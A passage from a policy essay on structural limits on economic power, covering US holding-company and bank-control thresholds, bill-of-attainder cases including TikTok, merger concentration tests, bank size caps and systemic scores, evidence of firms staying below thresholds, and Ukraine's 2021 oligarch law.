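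The Act became weaker although its percentages did not change. GAO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the SEC had never classed an investor with less than 10 per cent of the votes as a holding company. SEC staff instead sent such investors letters promising not to recommend action against them. From 1986, the letters covered investors with a growing list of rights to veto a utility's decisions. The staff did not want to publish a list of acceptable rights, because investors could combine rights in new ways. GAO thought minimum standards would still help.

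The auditors also reported concerns about mergers between distant utilities, which seemed to conflict with the single-area rule. In 2002 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider its approval of a merger between American Electric Power, based in Ohio, and Central and South West, based in Texas, because the agency had not properly explained how the two could form one regional system. The SEC also paid little attention to exemptions. In 2004 it reviewed all 81 companies that had certified themselves as exempt, but it could not reliably say how many others still relied on exemptions it had granted by order.

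Congress repealed the Act in August 2005, a month after the GAO report. Critics had argued for two decades that the Act had achieved its purpose, that it kept investment out of utilities, and that it obstructed efforts to restructure the industry. The SEC had also called for repeal or amendment. Opponents of repeal feared that the old financial abuses would return. Congress partly met that concern by giving the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity, limited new powers over holding companies.

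The claim that the Act had done its job is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that prevents pyramids will always look unnecessary once the pyramids have gone. The complaint about investment is stronger. An investor that crossed the 10 per cent threshold risked having to sell unrelated businesses, which gave companies in other industries a strong reason to stay below that threshold, even when their money might have been useful.

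### Banks, and control below 25 per cent

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 set a higher threshold and left a larger gap. It covered companies that held at least 25 per cent of the voting shares of each of two or more banks, or controlled the election of most of their directors, so a company with only one bank was exempt. A covered company needed approval from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to buy more banks, and it had to give up most businesses unrelated to banking.

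A company that owned only one bank could also own any other business. At first this mainly helped small local owners. Then in 1968 First National City Bank of New York, the forerunner of Citibank, placed itself under a new parent company that owned no other bank, and other large banks soon did the same. The number of banks a company owned was therefore a poor measure of the power Congress wanted to limit, since the law restricted the owner of two village banks but not the owner of one of the largest banks in the country.

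In 1970 Congress extended the Act to owners of a single bank, but the same amendments defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. Companies avoided the Act by buying banks and dropping one of the two activities, and Congress did not close this second gap until 1987. This is the only one of the three separations still in force, though in 1999 Congress allowed qualifying groups to combine banking with insurance and securities.

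The 1970 amendments also let the Federal Reserve find that an investor with less than 25 per cent of the votes had a "controlling influence" over a bank. The other two legal tests, based on votes and on the power to choose most directors, have clear thresholds, but Covington's *The Federal Reserve's Final Control Rule* (2020) notes that the influence test left investors very uncertain about whether they counted as controlling a bank. An investor with 9 per cent of the votes who chose the managers and was the bank's biggest customer might have more influence than a passive investor with 24 per cent.

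The Federal Reserve (2020) dealt with this by adopting graded presumptions, which took effect that April. It divided voting stakes below 25 per cent into four tiers, with boundaries at 5, 10 and 15 per cent, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Rule to Clarify Bank Control Determinations* (2020) reported. It then set limits for nine other kinds of relationship between the investor and the company. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control* (2020) explains that exceeding any one limit for the relevant tier is enough to trigger a presumption of control. The limits for three of the relationships show how the tiers tighten:

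| Share of votes | Directors chosen by the investor | Business with the investor, as a share of the company's yearly revenue or expenses | Senior managers in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9.99% | Control presumed at a quarter of the board | Control presumed at 10% | Control presumed at two, or if one is chief executive |
| 10 to 14.99% | A quarter | 5% | Two, or the chief executive |
| 15 to 24.99% | A quarter | 2% | One |

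An investor that holds 8 per cent of a company's votes and accounts for 7 per cent of its revenue triggers no presumption of control in the table. If the investor buys another 4 per cent of the votes, it moves up a tier, and the same business relationship triggers the presumption. The investor can then reduce its business with the company, sell some shares, or try to persuade the Federal Reserve at a hearing that it has no controlling influence.

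The Federal Reserve gives investors with less than 5 per cent of the votes much more freedom. It presumes that they do not control the company, and according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control* they can hold non-voting interests of up to 33 per cent. Even without votes, an investor that large may influence managers who want its money again. But the tiers are harder to evade than a single percentage limit, because an investor cannot simply swap votes for contracts and board seats. The tiers would also suit cloud companies' stakes in AI laboratories, which often come with large supply contracts.

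### Punishment without trial

Laws like these are open to the objection that Benjamin Constant made to ostracism, that they impose a loss on people whom no court has convicted. The American Constitution contains a narrower version of this objection in its ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named or easily identifiable persons without a trial. The English Parliament had used such laws to execute or banish its enemies and to take their property.

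A law is a bill of attainder only if it singles out particular parties and punishes them. Structural criteria often come close to meeting the first condition, since a high enough threshold may cover only two or three easily identified companies. Most of the argument is therefore about punishment, for which American courts use three tests. Under the historical test, judges compare the law with burdens that legislatures have used as punishments, such as confiscation or exclusion from a profession. The functional test is whether the burden reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment. The motivational test requires evidence that legislators meant to punish.

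Two older Supreme Court cases, about a bank's directors and a union official, shaped these tests. In 1933 Congress barred people who worked for firms "primarily engaged" in underwriting from serving as officers, directors or employees of many banks. Underwriting means buying new shares and bonds from their issuers to sell to the public. The Federal Reserve ordered several directors of a New Jersey bank, including one named Agnew, to leave because they worked for a securities firm. They argued that underwriting brought in less than half of the firm's income.

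In *Board of Governors v. Agnew* (1947), the Supreme Court sided with the Federal Reserve, reading "primarily" to mean substantially. The directors had behaved scrupulously towards the bank, but the Court thought this was irrelevant because the law was preventive. A director with securities to sell may be tempted to press them on the bank or its customers. The Court interpreted the statute and did not rule on attainder. Eighteen years later, the government relied on *Agnew* to defend a very different ban against an attainder challenge.

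The later ban, a 1959 law, made it a crime to serve as a trade union officer while a member of the Communist Party or within five years of leaving it. Congress wanted to prevent strikes called for political reasons. Archie Brown, an openly Communist dock worker in San Francisco, won election to his union's local board, and a court sentenced him to six months in prison, though nobody had accused him of planning a political strike. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four.

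Chief Justice Earl Warren distinguished the two laws by their reasons for excluding people. Selling securities while directing a bank creates a conflict of interest, whatever the person's character or opinions. The Communist ban depended on a judgement that members of one political group were likely to misuse union office. Warren wrote that Congress could make a general rule against people likely to cause political strikes, but could not itself decide who those people were.

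The bans also differed in how a person could escape them. A bank director could keep his seat by resigning from the securities firm, but Brown would have remained barred for five years after leaving the party because of his past membership, even though the supposed source of danger was gone.

Justice Byron White, writing for the dissenters, thought that both laws generalised about a group from past experience, and that Congress was entitled to do this. Both laws did generalise, as every structural rule must, but the banking law did so about a position that would tempt almost anyone, and the union law about the character and loyalties of the people it excluded. A ban on owning both a mine and the railway that serves it is like the banking law in this respect. Florence's ban on magnates is more like the union law, because it could apply to a man whose relative was a knight.

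Warren rejected the government's argument that the union ban was not punishment because it was meant to prevent future harm. He replied that prevention is one of the ordinary purposes of punishment, and that locking someone up for that reason still punishes him. A preventive aim was therefore not enough to save a law, though supporters of structural rules might be tempted to rely on one.

### The Bell companies

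The distinction in Brown is harder to apply when Congress names a company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 listed by name the Bell operating companies, the local telephone companies that AT&T had given up in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. One section allowed them to publish electronic information only through a separate affiliate or joint venture. Another barred them from offering long-distance service in their own regions until they opened their local networks to competitors and the Federal Communications Commission approved.

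A federal judge in Texas ruled at the end of 1997 that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, but an appeals court reversed him the following year. BellSouth, one of the companies' parents, brought two challenges in Washington in 1998 and lost both. In the first, the judges accepted that structural separation was costly but found it nothing like the burdens of traditional attainders. In the second, the court emphasised that the companies could always end the long-distance restriction by meeting its conditions. Bell Atlantic did this in New York, where it won approval to offer long-distance service in December 1999.

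The courts therefore gave less weight to whether Congress had named the companies than to what it had done to them. The rulings fit Agnew fairly well, because any owner of a local telephone monopoly would have a reason to obstruct long-distance competitors that needed its lines. The rulings also made it easier to restrict companies than people. A person excluded from a profession may lose a career, but a company kept out of one business can often earn money in another.

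### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok, a video app, and its Chinese parent company ByteDance, and required app stores and hosting companies to stop serving TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The law also set up a general procedure for other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Its criteria included more than a million monthly users and a test of foreign control. Either a combined stake of 20 per cent held by people or companies based in those countries or foreign direction alone met the control test. The President also had to find a significant threat to national security.

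TikTok and ByteDance sued. In its petition, TikTok (2024) objected that Congress had created one set of rules for a single named platform and another for everyone else, without making any legislative findings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company also claimed that a sale was not feasible, so the law would force it to shut down.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2024), rejected all the challenges that December. It accepted that the law was specific and assumed without deciding that companies can invoke the attainder ban, but found that the law was not a punishment. TikTok compared the law to confiscation and to exclusion from a profession. The judges replied that a sale is not a confiscation, and that the closest historical parallel was a restriction on lines of business, as in the Bell cases. TikTok could also return to the American market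 at any time after a qualifying sale.

The law did not have to be proportionate to pass the functional test. It would fail only if its burden was so excessive that the stated purpose could not be believed. The judges thought that removing a security risk was a conventional aim and that the law was preventive. This reasoning is close to the defence that Warren had rejected in Brown, so the ruling is more convincing where it relies on the possibility of a sale and on the difference between a company and a person. The judges dealt with the motivational test in only a few lines, because it requires unmistakable evidence of an intent to punish and TikTok had little more than stray remarks by members of Congress.

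Much of the opinion concerns free speech, but it also contains an unusually direct defence of structural restriction. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but the court held that the government could act on a reasonable prediction without waiting for the harm. TikTok had proposed a detailed security agreement instead, under which the software company Oracle would review its code and the government could order a temporary shutdown in some circumstances. Officials had refused because they could not monitor compliance and would have had to trust ByteDance, and the judges deferred to them. The Second Circuit had made a similar point about monopolists in 1945, when it declined to supervise their behaviour indefinitely.

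The restriction was only partly structural, because the judges also relied on evidence that ByteDance had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. A company with the same owners and a clean record would have had a somewhat better case, but might still have lost because the court gave so much weight to the government's predictions.

TikTok also argued that the law denied it equal protection by singling it out. The D.C. Circuit contrasted this with a 1988 case in which Congress had changed a media ownership rule in a way that affected only one publisher and had little connection to the rule's supposed purpose. Here the government had identified risks particular to TikTok and had negotiated with the company for years before Congress acted. The court also rejected TikTok's claim that the law took its property without compensation. TikTok had a brand, code and a large user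 base that it could sell, and the main obstacle to a full sale seemed to be China's export restrictions.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, but it considered only the free-speech challenge. The appeals court's reasoning on attainder therefore stands, but without the Supreme Court's endorsement. That reasoning is encouraging for anyone drafting a rule against named companies, but less so for a rule that would disqualify named individuals, because the appeals judges stressed how different companies are from people.

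President Trump delayed enforcement several times while he sought a deal. In December 2025, TikTok signed an agreement for a group of mostly American investors to take over its US operations through a joint venture. ByteDance would keep 19.9 per cent, just below the law's 20 per cent threshold. The law also prohibits continued cooperation with ByteDance on the video recommendation algorithm, so a stake below the threshold does not by itself show that ByteDance has given up control.

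## Market-share and asset thresholds, and how firms responded (1963–2023)

Companies near other numerical limits have often stopped just short of them, as ByteDance did with its stake in TikTok. American courts adopted a rough limit on market share in 1963, and Congress and bank regulators later set several size limits. Economists have since measured companies' responses, such as hiring one fewer worker or shrinking for a few days around New Year.

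### The presumption against large mergers

The Philadelphia National Bank and the Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank were the second and third largest banks in their area when they agreed to merge. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so a court normally has to predict how a market will work after the deal. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court simplified this task. If a merger gives one company an undue share of a market and significantly increases concentration, a court must block it unless there is clear evidence that competition is unlikely to suffer.

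In 1963, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a merger that would have given one bank at least 30 per cent of commercial banking in Philadelphia and the three counties around it. The Court was sure that this share was too high, but it declined to name the lowest share that would be. It also refused to count benefits outside the market, rejecting the banks' argument that Philadelphia needed a larger bank to attract business.

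The presumption was rebuttable, and its consequence was fairly mild. The banks could not merge, but each could still exceed a 30 per cent market share by winning customers.

For a while the courts applied a much stricter standard than the 30 per cent figure. In *United States v. Von's Grocery* (1966), the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had 7.5 per cent of local sales. The Court became more open to rebuttals in *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), which concerned two coal producers. The government relied on their past sales, but one of them had already committed most of its remaining coal to customers under long-term contracts, so its market share, though accurate, overstated its ability to compete.

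### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Unlike a single company's share, it reflects how the rest of the market is divided.

Suppose five companies have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, about 4.4 here. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight, so the leader, with three times the share of the smallest company, contributes nine times as much to the index.

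If the last two companies merge, their combined share is 25 per cent, which contributes 625 to the index instead of 325. The index rises by 300 to 2,550. The increase is always twice the product of the two merging companies' shares, in this case 2 × 15 × 10.

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce merger law, publish guidelines on which mergers they will challenge. Their 2010 guidelines presumed harm if a merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 200, to a level above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered these figures to 100 and 1,800. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, they also added a presumption that a merger is illegal if the merged company would have more than 30 per cent of the market and the index would rise by more than 100.

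The merger in the example triggers a presumption under both sets of guidelines, so it doesn't show what changed. The table adds two more mergers. In the second, the smallest company in the example is split into two companies with 5 per cent each, and one of them merges with the company that has 15 per cent. In the third, a company with 29 per cent buys one with 2 per cent, and 69 tiny companies share the rest.

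| Merger | Index afterwards | Rise | Merged share | 2010 presumption | 2023 index test | 2023 share test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 10% | 2,550 | 300 | 25% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15% and 5% | 2,350 | 150 | 20% | No | Yes | No |
| 29% and 2% | 1,030 | 116 | 31% | No | No | Yes |

The third merger leaves 69 competitors, so it is the hardest to object to, and only the new share test covers it. The agencies took the 30 per cent figure from Philadelphia National Bank, but that merger would have raised the index by roughly 600, about six times as much as the new test requires. The agencies cited experience and evidence since 2010 to justify returning to the 1,800 threshold, which the guidelines had used from 1982 to 2010, but critics complained that the agencies never identified any. The guidelines do not bind judges, and the Congressional Research Service thought in March 2024 that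 it was unclear whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies did.

These figures depend on what counts as the market. Suppose the five companies sell glass bottles, and a judge decides that plastic bottles from hundreds of small makers belong in the same market. If glass is 60 per cent of the wider market, the five shares fall to 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 per cent. The same merger now raises the index by only 108, to just over 900, and neither test applies. Companies therefore have good reason to argue for wide markets, and agencies for narrow ones. The EU's Digital Markets Act later avoided some of this argument by counting a company's users and revenue instead of its market share.

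### Breaking up companies without fault

Merger rules do nothing about companies that are already large. In late 1967, President Lyndon Johnson secretly asked Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago Law School, to lead a group of lawyers and economists reviewing the antitrust laws. *Introduction to The Neal Report and the Crisis in Antitrust* (Hovenkamp, 2009) reprints the main parts of the group's July 1968 report.

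The Neal Report focused mostly on oligopolies, which are markets dominated by a few sellers. Each seller knows that the others will react if it cuts its price, so all of them may keep prices high without an agreement. A conduct rule does little to stop this because, as the report noted, a court cannot order companies to ignore each other's existence. The Second Circuit's ruling against Alcoa did not help either, because it concerned one company with most of a market, not several that shared it.

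The group therefore proposed a Concentrated Industries Act. It would have covered industries in which four or fewer companies had at least 70 per cent of sales, if the industry mattered to the economy and had been concentrated for a long time. A court could have ordered any company with a share of 15 per cent or more in such an industry to sell parts of its business. According to Hovenkamp, the aim was to leave no company with more than 12 per cent.

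In the five-company example, the top four have 90 per cent of the market, so the proposed law would apply to all of them but not to the company with 10 per cent. Breaking them up would be far more drastic than blocking a merger. If each of the four split into the fewest equal parts that met the 12 per cent target, five companies would become eleven and the index would fall from 2,250 to about 920.

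The proposal was mild in some respects. Its only remedy was reorganisation, with no criminal penalties or damages. The group thought this would give companies less reason to hold back output to stay below the thresholds. Companies could also avoid a break-up by proving that it would cause a substantial loss of economies of scale (the savings from producing in large quantities). A special panel of judges would hear the cases with the help of its own economists.

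The group preferred fixed numbers because its members thought it virtually impossible to gather all the relevant facts about an industry, and doubted that even the best judges could weigh them properly. They admitted that their rules depended on a consensus of informed opinion rather than proof. But they refused to recommend limits on size alone, because they knew of no basis for deciding how large a company should be allowed to grow.

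Robert Bork, a law professor in the group that wrote the Neal Report, dissented from it. After Richard Nixon won the presidency, he appointed a rival group under the Chicago economist George Stigler, which rejected most of the report's warnings about concentration. Nixon's antitrust chief, Richard McLaren, released the Neal Report in 1969 without comment, as Time reported, and nobody in power acted on it.

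Senator Philip Hart of Michigan tried again in 1972 with an Industrial Reorganization Act, which he reintroduced the next year. His bill presumed that a company had monopoly power if any one of three conditions held:

1. Four or fewer companies had made at least half the sales in its market in any of the last three years.
2. Its average after-tax return on net worth had exceeded 15 per cent for five consecutive years out of the last seven.
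3. Its market had seen no substantial price competition among two or more companies for three consecutive years out of the last five.

A company could defend itself by showing that its power came solely from lawful patents or that a break-up would mean losing substantial economies. A new commission would study seven large industries, including cars, steel, energy and computers, and a special court would hear its cases.

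Hart's sales trigger was much broader than Neal's. According to the Neal Report, industries in which the top four firms had more than 70 per cent of sales produced nearly a tenth of American manufactured goods by value, and those above 50 per cent produced nearly a quarter. Hart's bill also covered regional markets, which are often more concentrated than national ones. The profit trigger was probably the weakest of the three. Inflation raises reported profits, so in the late 1970s it would have caught more companies even if none had become more powerful.

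The U.S. Senate's *The Industrial Reorganization Act* (1973) records six days of subcommittee testimony heard between March and May 1973. At a later hearing, Henry Manne, a professor of law and political science, gave the opponents' case. His *Testimony on the Proposed Industrial Reorganization Act of 1973* lists "dreams" that would have to come true. The commission and court would have to give up their enormous power once they had finished. They would have to know where one industry ended and another began, and break companies up without losing important efficiencies. New companies would have to keep entering markets where the government might punish them for succeeding.

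The last point applies more strongly to Hart's bill than to a limit on mergers, because a company could trigger the bill just by growing. The first point is a version of the problem with Henry VII's licences, since officials who can decide which large companies survive gain a lot of power themselves.

The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. Proposals for "no-fault" monopoly laws returned at the end of the decade, but Congress did not pass them either. A 1979 article that the Cato Institute publishes compared their reasoning to that of the economic laws of the Great Depression, which its author considered misguided.

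### Whether a large share is a sign of efficiency

The economist Harold Demsetz, who testified against the bill alongside Manne, attacked its main evidence. Many studies had found that concentrated industries were more profitable, and supporters of break-ups took this to mean that a few large companies were keeping prices high. In *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973), Demsetz suggested that some companies might be better than their rivals, and would then grow large, earn high profits and make their industry more concentrated.

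Demsetz proposed a way to tell whether large companies in concentrated industries earn high profits because they keep prices high or because they have lower costs. If they keep prices high, their small competitors can charge those prices too and should also do well. If they have lower costs, only they should earn unusual profits. Using tax data for 1963, Demsetz found that the largest companies' returns rose with industry concentration but small companies' returns did not, which fits the lower-cost explanation.

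One reply is that small companies may have high costs because they are small. Suppose large companies can make a product for $80 and a small one can make it for $98. If the large companies keep the price at $100 when competition would bring it down to $85, the small company earns only $2 a unit. Its low profits are consistent with high prices, and it would not survive at $85.

The Neal Report had also anticipated part of the objection. It noted that much smaller companies survived in most concentrated industries, which suggests that very large companies were not necessary for low costs. An efficient monopolist may also keep its savings as profit, so customers could gain from a break-up even if it raised costs somewhat. This seems right. The report was less convincing when it claimed that advantages such as good management could usually be transferred to the companies created by a break-up,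 because a single talented team cannot run three competing businesses.

Later researchers looked at prices instead of profits. If large companies are merely efficient, concentrated markets should not have higher prices. Leonard Weiss, an economist who had earlier defended the link between concentration and profits, collected studies in *Concentration and Price* (1989) that often found higher prices in markets with fewer sellers. Prices are better evidence than profits, though a remote town with high delivery costs may have both few shops and high prices without one causing the other.

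Demsetz showed that high profits could not establish whether concentration was harmful, which was a serious problem for a bill that used profits as a trigger. His argument matters less if the worry is a company's power over politics or over the people who depend on it, because an efficient company can have just as much of that power and may be even harder to replace.

### Limits on the size of banks

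The Neal group saw no basis for a limit on a company's size, but Congress adopted one for banks in 1994. The Riegle-Neal Act, which allowed banks to expand across state lines, barred a bank from buying another in a different state if the combined group would hold more than 10 per cent of insured deposits in the United States. In 2004 Bank of America bought FleetBoston and ended up just below the limit. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 closed some gaps in the deposit cap and added a similar cap on a financial company's share of the industry's total liabilities.

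Both caps restrict only growth by acquisition, so a bank can pass 10 per cent by attracting depositors. They also exempt purchases of failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase to buy most of the newly collapsed First Republic in May 2023, although it already held more than 10 per cent of deposits. The exception is understandable, because few other buyers could absorb a failed bank of that size over a weekend. But it let the country's largest bank grow in the same circumstances that had made people worry about large banks.

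Another threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act subjected bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision. They had to undergo regular stress tests and meet tougher standards for capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets a bank can sell quickly). Some banks just over the threshold argued that they were very different from the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015 Greg Becker, who ran Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018 but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve chose fairly light standards for those banks in 2019.

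Silicon Valley Bank then tripled in size in two years, to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They then guaranteed all of its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because they feared the panic would spread. The government therefore treated a bank below the $250 billion threshold as a danger to the whole system.

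The Federal Reserve's own review that April partly blamed the lighter rules. It estimated that under the liquidity standard in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. An earlier warning might have forced the bank to act. But the review also criticised supervisors, who had identified many of the problems and failed to make the bank fix them, so the effect of the threshold is hard to isolate.

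Total assets were also a poor indicator of the bank's vulnerability to a run. More than nine-tenths of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies that shared investors and heard the same rumours. A bank of the same size with millions of small savers would have been much less likely to lose a fifth or more of its deposits in a day. First Republic and Signature Bank, which also failed that spring, had no holding companies, so the stricter standards for holding companies would not have applied to them even with a $50 billion threshold.

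### A five-part score for the largest banks

Regulators use more than assets to assess the world's most important banks. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, introduced a score in 2011 that weights five categories equally. On each measure, a bank earns points according to its share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, so a 2 per cent share earns 200 points.

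A bank with an average of 130 points or more counts as globally systemic, meaning that its failure could damage the world financial system. It must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5 per cent for scores from 230 to 329, and more above that. National supervisors can depart from the score if they explain why.

The following bank is invented:

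| Category | Examples of what counts | Points in November | Points on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total lending and other exposures | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Loans to and from other financial companies | 200 | 200 |
| Substitutability | Payments and safekeeping of securities | 300 | 300 |
| Complexity | Derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) | 275 | 225 |
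| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 150 | 150 |
| Average | | 235 | 225 |
| Extra capital | | 1.5% | 1% |

The bank cuts its complexity score by less than a fifth and avoids half a percentage point of extra capital. If its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion, it avoids having to hold another $5 billion.

The score would capture a bank that is modest in size but handles a large share of the world's payments, which a limit on assets would not. However, its weights are a matter of judgement, and a bank can offset more danger in one category with less in another. Anyone designing a composite score for AI developers would have to make similar choices. The score is also relative, so if every large bank doubled its derivatives, no bank's score would change, although the system might be much more fragile.

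### Evidence of avoidance

The best-known measurement of companies staying below a threshold concerns French employment law. Companies that reached 50 employees took on many duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effects using records of French companies from 1995 to 2007. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in one year of the data, 416 manufacturers had 49 employees and only 160 had 50.

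They compared this pattern with an economic model of how large the companies would have grown without the rules. They estimated that the duties had the same effect as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that the rules cost France 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. The cost was so high partly because productive companies stopped growing, and workers bore most of the cost.

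The cluster of companies at 49 workers is hard to explain except as a response to the law. The estimates of the effect on national income are much less certain, because they depend on the model and on how wages adjust. Some of the cluster may also reflect underreporting. Claire-Lise Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, two French government statisticians, found in 2010 that the jump at 50 was far smaller in social security records than in companies' own tax returns. Some companies had perhaps hired a fiftieth worker without counting them, in which case the law limited growth less than the tax returns suggest, and more companies evaded it.

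Senator Hart had more success with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them. In 2001 Congress raised the reporting threshold for most deals to $50 million. Notifications fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, though a slump in takeovers accounts for part of the drop.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Thomas Wollmann, 2019) compares deals that no longer required notification with larger ones that still did. Government investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors increased sharply among these deals but not among the larger ones. Both groups went through the same slump, so the slump is unlikely to explain the increase.

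Wollmann found that companies made more of the deals they no longer had to report to the government. They did not necessarily shrink or disguise deals to avoid reporting them, and his comparison cannot establish how many of the extra mergers raised prices. Small deals may still be large in total. A company that buys thirty local rivals for $40 million each has spent $1.2 billion without having to report any of the purchases.

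In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found something closer to deliberate avoidance. They studied pharmaceutical companies that bought others with drugs in development. Buyers were less likely to continue developing drugs that would have competed with their own products than drugs that would not. The researchers estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the purchases served to eliminate a future competitor, and these purchases were unusually common just below the notification threshold. Drug projects often fail for scientific reasons, so a pattern across many deals does not prove the motive for any one of them.

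The banks' scores are weak in a different way, because regulators have mostly calculated them from balance sheets on one day of the year. In 2020, Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve examined quarterly reports from the largest American banks and found that scores dipped in the fourth quarter, mainly because the banks reduced their derivatives. Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik compared European banks in *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?* (2021) and found that globally systemic banks shrank more at year-end than the others.

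Banks also have other reasons to lower their reported figures in December, including taxes and the wish to look safe to investors. Comparing systemic banks with ordinary ones controls for the reasons both groups share, but the largest banks may also have more clients who close out trades before the holidays. Quarterly figures also don't show how long a dip lasts. If it lasts only a few days, the bank poses the same risk as before for the rest of the year but holds less capital against it.

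The Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 using yearly averages for many of the measures, and the Basel Committee made a similar proposal in 2024. Averages would cost banks more to report, but a bank could then lower its score only by staying smaller or simpler for months, as the extra capital requirement was meant to encourage.

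## Ukraine's oligarch law and its European critics (2021–2026)

The score for large banks combines several sources of danger because no single one identifies every important bank. Ukraine applied a similar idea to people in 2021. A few businessmen owned the country's main television channels and much of its energy and heavy industry, and they used their channels and money to support politicians who served their interests. Parliament passed a law against them on 23 September with 279 votes in the 450-seat chamber, according to TRT World's *Ukraine parliament passes law to order 'oligarchs' to stay out of politics*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed it that November, and in *President immediately signed the anti-oligarchic law passed by the Verkhovna Rada* (2021) his office presented it as part of Ukraine's path towards European integration.

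### Three criteria out of four

A later reform proposal, the *Draft Law of Ukraine* (2025), includes an English text of the 2021 law. A person is an oligarch if he or she meets at least three of these criteria at the same time:

1. Political involvement. The person holds high office, is close to or affiliated with someone who does, helps to run a party, or has financed a party, a political campaign or a rally with political demands.
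2. Influence over the media. The person owns or controls a media outlet. Control can come from a contract or from financing as well as from shares.
3. A monopoly business. The person owns a company that is a natural monopoly or dominates its market, and that has kept or strengthened its position for a year.
4. Wealth. The person's assets, including those of his or her companies, exceed one million times the subsistence minimum for a working-age adult (the official monthly cost of basic needs). That was about €70 million at the exchange rate the reformers used. Media holdings do not count towards the total.

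None of these criteria requires breaking a law. The first is also very easy to meet, because it has no minimum donation and no cut-off date. Lending a hall for a rally counts as financing the rally, even if one of the person's companies lends the hall.

Requiring any three of the four criteria produces some odd results. The owner of the only heating company in a small town would qualify if he also owned the local newspaper and had once given money to a party, even if he was not rich. A software billionaire who paid for a party's campaigns would meet only two criteria if she owned no media and no dominant company. The reformers objected that it makes no sense to call someone an oligarch who is either not rich or not involved in politics. They proposed requiring both wealth and political involvement, plus one of the other two criteria, and making the wealth threshold five times higher. Their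 version would exclude the heating-company owner but would still not cover the billionaire.

### The president's council and its register

The National Security and Defence Council decides who is an oligarch. The president heads this council (Bazhenova, 2021, *Ukrainian Authorities Declare War on the Oligarchs*), and its decision takes effect only when he issues a decree. The government, the central bank, the security service, the competition authority or any member of the council can propose a name.

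The council must send the person a notice at least ten working days before it meets. The person can reply in writing but can speak at the meeting only if the council agrees. The council may go ahead even if the notice never arrived or the person had a good reason for being absent.

It then enters the person in a public register, along with the reasons, the person's companies and the politicians who received the person's donations in the past three years. People on the register may not give money to parties, other candidates or political rallies, or buy large state companies in privatisations. They must declare their assets each year, as public officials do. Ministers, judges, senior civil servants and many others must report any conversation with them by the following day, whatever it was about.

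These measures impose extra duties and disqualifications but let an oligarch keep the fortune, the monopoly and the television channel. An oligarch can also run for office and pay for the campaign, because the ban on donations exempts a candidate's own election fund. But being on the register is unpleasant enough that an owner would have good reason to give something up to avoid it.

### Selling a television channel

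Suppose a businesswoman owns a food company worth €80 million that does not dominate its market, and a television channel worth €20 million. She has also paid for a party's advertising. She meets the criteria for politics, media and wealth, so the council can list her. She cannot undo the donation and does not want to sell the food company, so the channel is the easiest thing to give up.

| What she does with the channel | Does she still meet the media criterion? | Criteria met |
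|---|---|---|
| Gives it to her husband | Yes, because he is affiliated with her | 3 |
| Sells it to an acquaintance for €5 million | Yes, because a price far below market value counts against the buyer's reputation | 3 |
| Lends a buyer the money and keeps a say over programmes | Yes, because financing can give her control | 3 |
| Sells it for €20 million to an independent buyer with a clean record | No | 2 |

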